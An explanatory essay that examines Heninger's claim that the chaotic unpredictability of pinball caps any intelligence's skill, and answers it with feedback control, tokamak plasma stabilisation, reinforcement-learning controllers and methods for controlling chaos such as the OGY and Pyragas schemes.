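# Does unpredictability of a system limit an agent's ability to control it?

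## The argument that what cannot be predicted cannot be controlled

To predict a system is to say in advance what it will do. To control it is to reliably bring it to chosen states, or keep it there, by one's own actions. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot change when they happen, so prediction is not enough for control. Whether control requires prediction is harder to settle. Engineers, economists and mathematicians have all worked on versions of this question, and one recent dispute about it centers on a game of pinball.

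The example of pinball comes from Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies how artificial intelligence may develop. In pinball, a player launches a steel ball onto a sloping table full of obstacles and uses two flippers at the bottom to knock the ball back up before it drops between them. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculated how far ahead anyone could predict the ball's path and concluded that this limits how well anyone could play, however intelligent.

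### How an aiming error grows

Heninger simplifies the table to three round disks near the top, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The ball moves at constant speed across a flat, frictionless surface and bounces off the disks as light does off a mirror. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible, because it cannot slip past the flippers while it is there.

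Suppose the ball approaches a disk a little off centre. The distance by which its line of travel misses the centre is the impact parameter, b. Draw a line from the centre of the disk to the point where the ball strikes it, and let θ be the angle between that line and the ball's path. A head-on hit has θ = 0, and the geometry of the circle gives b = R sin θ. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It hits a slightly different spot, where the angle differs by dθ, and the same formula gives db = R cos θ dθ. Since a ball rebounds at the angle at which it came in, the difference counts twice, and the two paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other. They must then cross a gap of at least L before the next collision. By that time the distance between them is at least

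2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db.

The last step holds because cos θ is never greater than 1, so a glancing blow spreads the paths more than a head-on one. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, 2L/R is 5, so every bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. After N bounces, an initial error db₀ has grown to at least 5ᴺ db₀.

Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m in the ball's position, about the width of an atom. After 8 bounces the error is still only about 0.04 mm, and after 10 it is about 1 mm. After 11 it is half a centimetre, and after 12 it is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. If two balls started an atom's width apart, one could now hit the next disk squarely while the other missed it.

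Better equipment helps little. If the launcher is accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, the ball's path becomes unpredictable at the seventh bounce. Making the launcher ten thousand times more accurate, to about the width of an atom, adds only five more bounces.

### Chaos, and how fast it destroys a forecast

Physicists call this kind of motion chaotic. The ball follows fixed rules with no element of chance, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Henri Poincaré described the effect in 1908, after struggling with the motion of the planets. The best-known example is the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's computer model of the weather. According to Big Think, Lorenz re-entered his data to run the program for longer. Two runs whose starting conditions differ imperceptibly stay close for a while, then diverge until they seem unrelated.

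The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast this happens. It is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, so that an initial error δ₀ grows after a time t to roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which a small forecasting error compounds. An error that doubles every day has an exponent of about 0.7 per day and grows about a thousandfold in ten days. For Heninger's pinball, the exponent is at least ln 5, or about 1.6, per bounce.

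This sets a prediction horizon, the time up to which a forecast is accurate enough to use. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ, the horizon is about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). The horizon grows only logarithmically as the starting error δ₀ shrinks, which is why the better launcher gained so few bounces. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), which introduces the investigation that includes the pinball piece, makes the same point about forecasting in general, that reducing the initial uncertainty yields only logarithmic returns. Heninger and Johnson put the horizon for weather at about ten days and write that, beyond it, a simulation does worse than a guess based on local historical climate records.

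Heninger claims that no intelligence could forecast a game of pinball, whatever its computing power. His argument depends on a minimum error that nobody can remove. He sets this minimum at the width of an atom and appeals to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing a particle's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. In an appendix, he sketches a quantum version of the game in which the ball is a small packet of waves. The centre of the packet follows the classical path, and the packet's width grows at the classical Lyapunov rate.

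The appeal to Heisenberg is probably too quick. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be defined, but a heavy object can still have very precise values of both. For an 80-gram ball that crosses the gap at a metre per second, the best compromise leaves an uncertainty in position of about 10⁻¹⁷ m, far below the width of an atom. If the uncertainty grows by a factor of 5 per bounce, this would stretch the horizon from 12 bounces to about 22. In practice the disks consist of jiggling atoms, and their roughness would spoil the forecast well before then. Heninger's argument about skill would work as well with 22 bounces as with 12, because it requires only a short horizon that intelligence cannot extend much.

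### From the ball to the player

So far there is no skill in the story, only a ball. The argument as a whole has four steps:

1. In a chaotic system any error about the starting state grows exponentially, and some error always remains.
2. So no intelligence can predict the system's trajectory beyond a short horizon.
3. An agent that cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. **(This is the disputed premise.)**
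4. So skill in dealing with a chaotic system has a ceiling, and more intelligence does not raise it.

Critics have mostly not disputed the physics. Some objected that unpredictability depends on the observer, since someone with better instruments may be able to predict a system that others cannot. That is true of many systems that people call unpredictable, but Heninger chose an atom-sized error to cover every possible observer, and this more or less works for a ball that nobody touches.

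The dispute is over the step from prediction to performance, which may be called the planning premise. Heninger states it in his conclusion: without prediction, "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". He already relies on it in his introduction, where he says that nobody can *make* the ball bounce among the disks more than 12 times because nobody can launch or measure it with better than atomic precision. The calculation is about predicting the bounces. Making them happen is, at least on the face of it, a different problem, and he gives no separate derivation for it.

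He does observe that experts keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table where they can. He explains this by saying that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot guarantee that it will stay out of the gap between the flippers. But a player who saves the ball 99 times in 100 is performing consistently well, even without a guarantee of saving the next one. If the planning premise is about guarantees, it may be true but have little bearing on skill.

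In a milder version of the argument, Heninger and Johnson write that a chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence", but they add that intelligence does not become useless there. This is different from claiming that there is a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. A runner who trains twice as hard for half the improvement is still getting faster. The two essays use both ideas.

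The planning premise fits open-loop control, in which an agent follows a plan fixed in advance and does not look at what happens. Someone who sets the shower tap to the mark that worked yesterday and steps in is acting in open loop. Someone who holds a hand under the water and adjusts the tap until it feels right is using feedback, which means measuring the system repeatedly and choosing each action from the latest measurement. If a neighbour then runs a bath and the water goes cold, that is a disturbance, an outside influence that the agent did not choose. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may observe, such as turning the tap a little towards hot when the water is too cold and a little back when it is too hot. An open-loop plan is also a policy, but a poor one that prescribes the same actions whatever the agent observes.

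Heninger's idealised player works in open loop, unable to influence the ball after launching it because there are no flippers near the three disks and no way to nudge the ball between them. For such a player, predicting the path and choosing it are very nearly the same task. To send the ball along a chosen sequence of 12 disks, the player must start it inside a window that narrows by a factor of at least 5 with each disk and is about as wide as an atom by the twelfth. A player who cannot predict the path cannot hit that window, so the planning premise looks sound in this case.

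The argument is much less clearly sound when the player can act during the game, for instance by correcting the ball at each bounce, because the derivation doesn't include such a player.

### What "cannot predict" may mean

People use the words "cannot predict" for quite different kinds of ignorance, and part of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

Someone who stirs milk into coffee cannot predict how each thread of milk will curl, but knows that the coffee will be evenly brown in half a minute. Predicting the threads would require trajectory prediction, which means saying in detail which states a system will pass through. Heninger and Johnson say that in relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion can be predictable even where its course is not. They list as exceptions systems whose statistics also drift unpredictably and systems whose long-run behaviour depends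 on how they started.

A driver in traffic, by contrast, can predict where the car in front will be in a second, to within a metre or so, but not where it will be in ten minutes. The car's trajectory is predictable up to some horizon, as is that of every chaotic system whose state is known. Even in Heninger's game, a launch accurate to an atom's width would make the first eight bounces predictable to within a fraction of a millimetre.

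A guest might instead have to call heads or tails before a fair coin lands. This ignorance is more serious because it concerns the result the guest cares about, and no policy for choosing the calls will be right more than half the time in the long run. The guest lacks outcome prediction, which means saying whether a goal will be reached, given how the agent acts, without specifying the path.

Heninger's calculation is about trajectories beyond a horizon. It shows almost nothing about outcomes, and where it does bear on them, the results are a bit awkward for the argument. The gaps between the three disks are wider than the disks, so most launches will lose an untouched ball within a few bounces. Anyone can therefore forecast with fair confidence that the ball will soon be gone, even though its path is unpredictable and the outcome is bad for the player. Heninger also removes the table's slope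 and argues that if this simplified game is impossible to predict, the real one must be too. That is reasonable for trajectories, but on a sloping table, unlike a flat one, we can predict that the ball will normally come back down towards the flippers, whatever it does among the obstacles.

The planning premise means different things depending on the kind of prediction involved. If it is about predicting outcomes, it is close to true by definition. Control means reaching a goal reliably, and anyone who knows that an agent does this can forecast that it will do so again. So if nobody could make that forecast under any policy open to the agent, the agent does not have control. But the pinball calculation does not show that outcomes are unpredictable in this way for a player who keeps acting.

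If the premise is instead about trajectories, it connects with the physics, and the argument is at least valid. But the premise then makes the strong empirical claim that nobody does consistently well in any system whose detailed course they cannot foresee, and a single good counterexample would refute it. Heninger's phrase "what will happen" fits both readings. A defender could also choose an intermediate premise, such as that an agent must foresee the trajectory for as long as it takes to respond. This weaker premise would support only a weaker limit on control.

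### Two extreme positions

The two essays also appeared on an online forum, where readers argued about the link between prediction and control, and some took nearly opposite positions.

In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay, one participant proposed calling chaotic systems "steerable". Small causes have large effects in such systems, so an agent that knew the dynamics and the present state could direct one with arbitrarily weak pushes. The reply was that anyone who knew those things precisely could also predict the system, and that if it is unpredictable in practice, people do not know them. A commenter who agreed with this reply stated the general principle that there is "no ability of an agent to control beyond that agent's ability to predict". This claim is stronger than Heninger's argument needs, because it applies to every system, chaotic or not. The commenter also insisted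 that the agent that controls must be the one that predicts, so a better-equipped observer's ability to predict the ball's path does not help the player.

A reader who later reviewed the pinball essay for the forum accepted its mathematics, given its assumptions, but rejected the inference drawn from it, arguing that how hard a thing is to predict has no relation to how hard it is to control. The reviewer cited the record of expert pinball players as evidence. The reviewer thought the essay deserved −4 in a vote where the lowest mark was −9, and said that only the correct mathematics kept it from getting the lowest mark.

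Both statements are sweeping, and different evidence would refute each. The commenter's principle would fail if an agent could reliably get what it wants from a system whose relevant future it cannot foresee, though this depends on what counts as "relevant". The principle is hard to fault if it is about predicting outcomes, but if it is about predicting trajectories, skilled players of chaotic games count against it. The reviewer's claim of "no relation" would fail if better forecasts regularly improved control, or if some measurable kind of unpredictability made control impossible in some systems. Someone can reject the commenter's principle without accepting the reviewer's claim.

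The longest reply to Heninger came from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who called the argument a non sequitur because it draws a conclusion about skill from an idealised system with no agent in it. Gwern added that the conclusion would have been the same if the calculation had given 13 bounces or 1,200. Gwern denied that there is any general relationship between how hard an environment is to model many steps ahead and how much an agent can achieve in it. Instead, Gwern argued that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another, so an agent that reacts very fast can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions.

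## How feedback replaces a long forecast

Heninger's player launches the ball and cannot touch it again. A player who can measure and push the ball at every step has a much easier task, because an error can grow for only one step before the next push. The precision this player needs therefore does not depend on the length of the game.

### One variable, pushed back at every step

Let x(t) be how far a system is from where the agent wants it at step t. The simplest system in which errors grow is

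x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a > 1.

Here a is the factor by which an error grows in one step, u(t) is the agent's push, and w(t) is the disturbance. The agent cannot predict w(t) and knows only that its size never exceeds W.

If the agent does nothing, the starting error grows to aᵗ x(0) after t steps, and every disturbance grows at the same rate once it arrives. An open-loop plan, which is a fixed list of pushes, shifts the whole path, but the gap between two paths that start slightly apart still grows by a factor of a at each step.

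Now let the agent measure the system. Each reading is x(t) + n(t), where the measurement error n(t) is never larger than ε. The agent multiplies the reading by a and pushes that much the other way, so u(t) = −a(x(t) + n(t)). Putting this into the first equation gives

x(t+1) = a x(t) − a(x(t) + n(t)) + w(t) = −a n(t) + w(t).

The old error x(t) cancels, leaving only the latest measurement error, multiplied once by a, and the latest disturbance. After the first push, the error therefore never exceeds aε + W, however long the process runs. Measurement errors do not compound, because each new reading includes any error left by the last push.

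This agent looks only one step ahead, but it can predict that the system will be somewhere in the permitted band ten steps from now, even though errors in this system grow exponentially when nobody acts. It can predict this outcome without predicting the system's trajectory within the band, which depends on measurement errors and disturbances that have not happened yet.

The guarantee lasts forever only if the disturbances stay within their limit. Nakahira and Chen's *An integrative perspective to LQ and ℓ∞ control* points out the same drawback in ℓ∞ control, which can handle only bounded disturbances. A single larger disturbance will throw the system out of the band, and whether it comes back depends on how hard the agent can push.

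### Pinball with a nudge

For pinball, a is 5, so an error grows fivefold with each bounce. Suppose that after each bounce the player could see the ball's position to within 1 mm and nudge it, adding at most 1 mm of error at the next disk. The ball would then stay within 5 × 1 + 1 = 6 mm of its intended line. The disks have a radius of 2 cm, so the ball would keep hitting the right disk however many times it bounced. Without nudges, a launch error of 1 mm grows to 2.5 cm in two bounces, which is enough to miss.

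Heninger's factor of 5 is only a minimum, and it leaves out the error in the ball's direction that each bounce passes on to the next. For a ball going straight back and forth between two disks, including this error raises the factor to nearly 7. With the same measuring and nudging errors, the ball would then stay within about 8 mm, which is still well inside the disk.

The nudges are sometimes large. In the worst case, the player measures an error of 7 mm and has to move the ball's arrival point by 35 mm over a gap of only 5 cm. Halving both the measuring error and the nudging error would halve that shift.

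The 12-bounce limit still holds for a game without nudges. A player who may nudge the ball between bounces faces the same geometry and the same growth of errors, but can keep the ball going with equipment far cruder than an atom-sized launcher.

### Cancelling a disturbance nobody has identified

The rule so far does not eliminate the error caused by a constant disturbance. Suppose an unnoticed tilt in the table shifts the ball 4 mm to the left at every bounce. Even with perfect measurements, a player who fully corrects each miss will miss by 4 mm again on the next bounce.

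Engineers deal with this by integral action, which means that the controller also pushes against the running total of its past errors. Call the total S(t), including the latest error, and let k be a fraction between 0 and 1. Leaving measurement error aside, the new rule is

u(t) = −a x(t) − k S(t).

With a constant disturbance d, the next error is x(t+1) = d − k S(t). As long as the ball misses to the left, the total S(t) grows, and so does the extra push to the right. The total can stop changing only when the error is zero, which happens when k S(t) equals d. On the tilted table, with k = ½, the successive errors are 4 mm, 2 mm, 1 mm, 0.5 mm and so on.

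The player doesn't need to know or even suspect that the table is tilted. The final running total is arguably an estimate of the tilt, but the player gets it from the misses, without a theory of the table.

Integral action works against disturbances that stay constant for a while. It does little against random knocks, because the accumulated error is always a few steps behind. It also cannot correct a biased instrument. If the camera reads 2 mm too far to the left, the controller will settle the ball 2 mm too far to the right and measure no error. Many industrial controllers use PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control, which combines integral action with a push proportional to the present error and a term for how fast the error is changing.

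### What the controller must still know

Feedback requires some knowledge of how the system responds to control. Suppose the controller assumes that a push of u moves the system by u, but the push actually moves it by bu. Under the simple rule, each step then multiplies the error by a(1 − b). The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so b must be within 1/a of its assumed value of 1.

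For the nudged pinball, the player must therefore know the strength of the nudge to within 20%, which is fairly demanding. In a system whose errors grow by only 10% per step, the push could be anywhere from a tenth of the expected strength to nearly twice it, and the error would still die away. In both systems, a push in the wrong direction makes the error grow faster than doing nothing would. A backwards nudge in pinball multiplies the error by 10 at each bounce.

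So the controller does need to predict roughly which way and how strongly its own action will push the system over the next step. This supports the weaker version of the planning premise, that an agent must foresee the system's behavior for as long as it takes to respond. It does not support the stronger version that Heninger's ceiling on skill requires, that the agent must foresee the whole game.

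Acting more often makes even the short prediction easier. If an error grows fivefold in a second and a controller acts once a second, the effect of each correction must be within 20% of what was intended. If the controller acts ten times a second, the error grows only about 17% between corrections, and the effect of each correction can be off by up to 85%. This helps the nudging pinball player less, because the error grows mostly at the moment the ball bounces off a disk, but in many unstable systems errors grow smoothly.

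### Sticks and ping-pong balls

One such system is the inverted pendulum, a stick balanced upright on a moving support. Near the vertical, the lean of a uniform stick of length ℓ grows exponentially at a rate of √(3g/2ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a stick one metre long, the lean doubles about every 0.18 seconds. If the stick starts at rest a tenth of a degree off vertical and nobody intervenes, it will lean by 30 degrees after about 1.7 seconds. Yet many people can balance such a stick on a hand for much longer, without knowing which way it will be leaning five seconds later.

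A 15 cm pencil is much harder. Its lean doubles every 0.07 seconds, and human vision is slow by comparison. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, put the delay from the retina to the eye muscles at around 100 milliseconds when the eye follows a moving object, and a hand is unlikely to respond faster. In that time the long stick's lean grows by about half, while the pencil's nearly triples. The physics is the same for both, and neither is chaotic. The pencil simply leaves the person less time. (Shaking the pivot fast enough can hold a pendulum up with no measurement at all, though that is a different trick.)

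Gwern's examples included the Octo-Bouncer, a robot built by the electrical engineer Tobias Kuhn that keeps a ping-pong ball bouncing on a clear horizontal plate. According to PJRC's *Octo-Bouncer Automatic Ping Pong Bot*, a camera under the plate films the ball, software analyses 120 frames a second, and four motors move the plate to meet each bounce. A ball that rises 20 cm is in the air for about 0.4 seconds, so the software analyses nearly 50 frames between hits.

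Hackaday's *Robotic Ball Bouncer Uses Machine Vision to Stay on Target* (2020) describes how Kuhn's earlier machine used microphones to locate the ball by the sound of each bounce. A later version of the Octo-Bouncer added a prediction of where the ball will hit, according to Robotic Gizmos' *Octo-Bouncer Advanced Bouncing Robot*. This forecast extends only to the next bounce.

The evidence here is a little thin because it comes from short articles for hobbyists, which don't include logs of how long the runs lasted. PJRC gives the goal as keeping a ball in motion for hours. Hackaday's *Robotic Ball-Bouncing Platform Learns New Tricks* (2021) describes the plate's adjustments as minute and mentions that one occasional behavior of the ball remains a mystery.

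The robot also has an easier job than the nudged pinball player, because a flat plate does not magnify errors as a round disk does. If the ball leaves a level plate slightly off the vertical, it drifts sideways by about the same amount with every bounce, so its error grows linearly rather than exponentially.

### Holding a plasma in place

Fusion research provides better measurements and a system that is actually unstable. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Physicists stretch the plasma vertically to improve its performance, but this makes its vertical position unstable. If the plasma drifts slightly up or down, the magnetic forces push it further in the same direction.

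Humphreys, Casper and colleagues studied this instability on several existing machines to help design ITER, a large international tokamak in France (*Experimental vertical stability studies for ITER performance and design guidance*). They give a maximum growth rate of about 20 per second for ITER's baseline design. At that rate, an uncorrected drift would grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 50 milliseconds.

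The usual remedy is fast, fairly simple feedback. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin et al., 2025) describes the standard system at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. One loop corrects the plasma's shape 4,000 times a second, and another corrects its height 20,000 times a second. Both use PID rules to turn the measured error into commands for the magnetic coils.

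Gwern used tokamaks as a counterexample to Heninger because plasmas are extremely chaotic. That is true of the turbulence inside them, but these two loops control the plasma's height and outline. The vertical drift is an ordinary exponential instability, like the falling stick. The loops neither forecast nor suppress the turbulence, which keeps carrying heat outwards while the plasma stays in place. So tokamaks are good evidence that an agent can control the quantities it cares about without predicting all the underlying processes, but weaker evidence that it can control chaos itself.

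Subbotin and colleagues replaced the feedback loop that controls the plasma's shape with a neural network. They trained it by reinforcement learning, letting it try actions in a simulator and rewarding it for keeping the plasma close to a target shape. On the real machine, the network takes in raw magnetic readings and sends new commands to the coils every 250 microseconds.

Training gave future rewards so little weight that the network's planning horizon was about 10 milliseconds. Yet in one experiment it controlled the plasma for 3 seconds, 300 times that horizon and three times as long as any training episode. When the operators switched off the separate feedback loop for the plasma's height during the run, control was no worse. A second generation of controllers mostly kept the plasma's outline within 1.2 cm of the target on average.

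The method still relied on a lot of prediction before the runs, because a network needed about 500,000 interactions with the simulated plasma to learn its policy. In the 3-second run, which used more heating than the reference case, the network kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues think differences between the simulated and real plasma account for most of the remaining error. Correcting for a running total of the shape error might have reduced this offset, but the network never calculates the plasma's shape.

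A 2026 experiment on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, allows a rough comparison of control with and without direct feedback. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to calculate which coil currents should produce a desired plasma shape, given estimates of the plasma's internal state. Conventional feedback loops controlled the currents and the plasma's position. The plasma's innermost and outermost points, which had no direct feedback, ended up about 5 mm from their targets, and the error looked systematic. The radial position, which had its own feedback loop, was only about 1 mm off. The comparison isn't exact because these are different quantities, but Wang and colleagues suggest adding feedback on the shape.

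In another of their experiments, the system began shutting down the plasma early, as intended. A separate protection system wrongly classified the rapid fall in current as a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and quickly disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption.

Learned control has since spread to other machines. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites 2026 work on shape control under large transient disturbances at EAST, a Chinese tokamak.

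### Trading speed, prediction and force

Gwern claims that speed, prediction and force can substitute for one another. This seems right over a useful range, but as an agent has less of one, the amount it needs of the others rises quickly, and some shortages cannot be made up at all.

Tokamaks provide the best test of speed against force. Humphreys and colleagues asked how far a plasma can drift before the control system can no longer bring it back. If V is the highest voltage available, γ the growth rate of the drift and T the delay before the power supply responds, the largest recoverable drift is roughly proportional to

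(V/γ) e^(−γT).

Doubling the voltage doubles the recoverable drift, but the drift shrinks exponentially as the delay grows. A short delay has little effect. With ITER's growth time of 50 milliseconds and a power supply that responds in 10, the delay reduces the recoverable drift by about 18%. If the supply took 50 milliseconds, the designers would need 2.2 times the voltage to recover the same drift, and at 150 milliseconds they would need 16 times. Extra voltage also stops helping once the coils reach their maximum current, which limits recovery at Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT.

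Control also depends on where the force acts. Adding two better-placed coils at DIII-D roughly doubled the largest drift the controller could correct. In simulations, Kessel, Heitzenroeder and Jun found that coils inside the vessel need significantly less power than coils outside it (*Plasma Vertical Control with Internal and External Coils in Next Step Tokamaks*).

Researchers on several machines measured the recoverable drift by switching off vertical control, letting the plasma drift for a chosen time and then applying full voltage against the motion. At DIII-D, the results agreed reasonably well with the calculations over a range of growth rates. At NSTX, the plasma could recover from a drift of 24 cm, give or take 8 cm, whereas a detailed model had predicted 37 cm. The calculated trade-off seems about right, but engineers should leave a generous margin.

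Feedback control also depends on measurement quality. At DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod, control became marginal when the largest drift the system could stop was five to eight times the typical noise in the measured height, and it failed when that drift was about twice the noise. In *Plasma vertical stabilisation in ITER*, Gribov, Kavin and colleagues therefore assess ITER's system by the largest drift it can stop and the most noise it can tolerate.

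For speed against prediction, the clearest evidence comes from cycling. Nakahira and colleagues modelled a mountain biker's distance from the middle of the trail with the one-variable equation above, but with a = 1, so that errors persist without growing. For disturbances of size 1, they proved that the worst error is at least

max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1).

R is the number of bits that reach the controller at each step. T is the delay in responding minus any advance warning, so a rider who sees a bend half a second early can respond half a second more slowly. Prediction makes up for delay in this way until the warning is as long as the delay. Further warning doesn't directly change this term, but it leaves time for slower and more accurate signals.

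A rider can see bends in a trail coming, but usually not bumps. Nakahira and colleagues had people steer along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel. The error with both bends and jolts was roughly the sum of the errors with each alone, which fits a model where a slow planning loop handles the bends and a fast reflex handles the jolts.

They also suggest a demonstration. If you hold your head still and move your hand from side to side, the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles a second. If you hold your hand still and shake your head, the hand stays sharp up to about 20 cycles a second. Following the hand relies on vision, which has a delay of about 100 milliseconds, while a reflex driven by the inner ear compensates for head movements in about 10 milliseconds.

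Delay is harder to compensate for when errors grow. Suppose the nudged pinball player has to act on a measurement taken one bounce earlier. Even if the player uses it perfectly to work out where the ball should be now, the worst miss rises from 6 mm to 31 mm, which is more than the radius of a disk. Measuring to within a tenth of a millimetre would reduce it to 8.5 mm, so better measurement can compensate for one bounce of delay. It can't compensate for two, because the 1 mm errors in the nudges could by themselves grow to 31 mm before the player saw their effects. The player would have to nudge more precisely or react faster.

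## Steering chaotic systems with small corrections

The balanced stick and the drifting plasma are unstable but not chaotic, and the pinball player sometimes has to nudge the ball hard. A chaotic system that the agent is allowed to adjust only slightly is a tougher test of the planning premise. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to hold such a system in a regular rhythm with small, well-timed changes to one of its settings.

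Their method relies on the unstable periodic orbits within chaotic motion, of which there are typically infinitely many. A periodic orbit is a cycle that the system would repeat forever if it started exactly on it. Because these orbits are unstable, even a tiny error grows and soon carries the system away. But the system eventually comes close to each orbit again, and a small push is then enough to steer it toward that orbit.

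### Waiting for the right moment

The method has five steps:

1. Record the system's behaviour, find some of its short periodic orbits and choose the one that gives the best performance.
2. Use the same records to estimate how errors grow near that orbit and how the orbit moves when the setting changes a little.
3. Leave the system alone until its state happens to come close to the orbit.
4. Change the setting slightly, so that the next state lands on the orbit or on a path that leads into it.
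5. Measure again and repeat.

Nobody needs to know the system's equations, because the estimates in step 2 come from recordings.

The logistic map, a one-line model of a population that outgrows its food supply, shows how this works:

x′ = r x (1 − x).

Here x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible, x′ is next year's, and r is the growth rate. At r = 3.8, x jumps irregularly between roughly 0.18 and 0.95. If x were exactly 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.7368, it would stay the same every year. This fixed point is the simplest periodic orbit.

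If x is a small distance δ above the fixed point, the next value is about 1.8δ below it, so errors change sides and nearly double each time. Raising r by a small amount Δr lifts the next value by 0.7368 × 0.2632 × Δr, or 0.194 Δr. The next deviation is therefore about

−1.8 δ + 0.194 Δr,

which is zero when Δr is about 9.28 δ.

Suppose x is 0.7400, which is 0.0032 above the fixed point. If the agent does nothing, the next value will be 0.7311, which is 0.0057 below it. If the agent raises r by 0.029 for one step, the next value will be within 0.0001 of the fixed point. The remaining error arises because the calculation treats the curved map as a straight line. The next correction nearly removes this error.

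Suppose the agent can change r by at most 0.05, a little over 1% of its value. The correction then works only when x is within about 0.0054 of the fixed point, and outside this window the agent does nothing. The window covers about 1.4% of the range over which x varies. If x visited all parts of that range equally often, it would land in the window about once every 70 steps, but its visits are uneven, so this is a rough estimate.

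The agent cannot predict which step will bring x into the window, but it can be practically certain that one will. It can therefore predict the outcome without predicting the trajectory, even though the system is chaotic by any definition. This contradicts the planning premise if that premise is about predicting trajectories.

Halving the cap on changes in r halves the window and roughly doubles the wait for the state to enter it. With two variables, the state must come close in two directions at once, so the wait grows a bit faster as the cap shrinks. Ott and colleagues derived a power law for this wait and tested it on the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example, averaging over 128 random starts for each cap. The simulated waits fit the law well, with some scatter. In that example, halving the cap makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long.

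Ott and colleagues consider chaos an advantage. Small changes to a system in a stable cycle can alter that cycle only slightly. A chaotic system has many different cycles, and the same small changes, timed differently, can select any one of them. Ott and colleagues speculate, without offering evidence, that brains may need chaos for this flexibility.

### Noise and delay

Random disturbances can push the state back out of the window. As with the nudged pinball, each correction cancels the effect of earlier disturbances, so only the latest one remains. The logistic map's controller therefore keeps control as long as no disturbance exceeds 0.0054.

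If the disturbances follow a bell curve, one will eventually exceed the 0.0054 limit. When their standard deviation is a quarter of the limit, this happens about once in 16,000 steps, so a wait of 70 steps to regain control hardly matters. Doubling the standard deviation to half the limit makes it happen about once in 22 steps, and the system then spends most of its time out of control.

Ott and colleagues found the same alternation in 1,500 steps of a noisy Hénon map. The state stayed near the fixed point except during occasional bursts of chaotic motion, which were rarer when the noise was weaker.

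The controller must also act in time. When a system cycles faster than the equipment can measure and respond, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) calculate the correction one or more cycles ahead (*History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*). Any new disturbance grows during this delay, by a factor of 1.8 per step in the logistic example.

### Comparing the system with its own past

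In 1992 the physicist Kestutis Pyragas proposed a method that needs even less knowledge. If a system is on an orbit with period τ, its state now is the same as it was a time τ ago. The controller therefore pushes in proportion to the difference between the two:

u(t) = K [y(t − τ) − y(t)].

Here y is the measured quantity and K sets the strength and direction of the push. Once the system is on the orbit, the difference is zero and the push stops. Pyragas's method requires only the orbit's period, which an experimenter can look for by trying different delays until the push dies away. doc.surf's *Control of chaos*, which describes this and the 1990 method as the two basic approaches, states instead that both require finding the orbits beforehand.

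On the logistic map, this means shifting each new value by k times the latest change in x. Near the fixed point, the deviation δ then follows

δ(n+1) = −1.8 δ(n) + k [δ(n) − δ(n−1)].

The deviation decays to zero for any k between 0.4 and 1. At k = 0.5, it shrinks by about 30% per step on average. The controller brings the system to the fixed point, 0.7368, without using that value or any estimate of it.

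In this example, the push must go in the same direction as the latest change, because the map sends deviations to the opposite side of the fixed point. If the slope at the fixed point were below −3 or above 1, instead of −1.8, no value of k would work, but the 1990 method could handle either case, given precise enough measurements.

### A ribbon, a heart and a spacecraft

Less than six months after the 1990 method appeared in print, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano submitted the first report of its use on a physical system. Their system was a thin magnetoelastic ribbon, a metal strip whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field, clamped upright at its base. They applied a field that rose and fell, which made the ribbon bend and sway chaotically. By measuring its position once per cycle of the field, they could estimate the quantities the method requires without equations for the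 ribbon. By making small adjustments to the steady part of the field, they could then hold the ribbon in a motion that repeated every cycle or every two cycles, and switch between the two at will.

In 1992 Alan Garfinkel, working with Spano, Ditto and James Weiss, tried a version of the method on pieces of rabbit heart. They used the drug ouabain to make the tissue beat irregularly. A computer compared each interval between beats with the one before, and when the intervals came near an unstable regular rhythm, it fired an electrical pulse to bring the next beat forward. A pulse cannot delay a beat, so the team could correct errors in only one direction. They reported regular beating in eight of eleven trials.

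This result is some way from a treatment for human arrhythmias, since a piece of drugged tissue is much simpler than a whole heart. It also does not prove that the beating was chaotic, because feedback can stabilise a rhythm that random noise keeps disturbing.

NASA launched ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind from a point between the Earth and the Sun. In 1982, after it had finished that work, mission planners began steering it towards a comet. Small engine burns put it on a path through the shifting gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun, where slight differences in course soon become large ones. After several passes of the Moon, the last about 120 km above the surface, it reached the tail of Comet Giacobini–Zinner in September 1985. Physics Today's *Controlling chaos* cites the mission planners' account.

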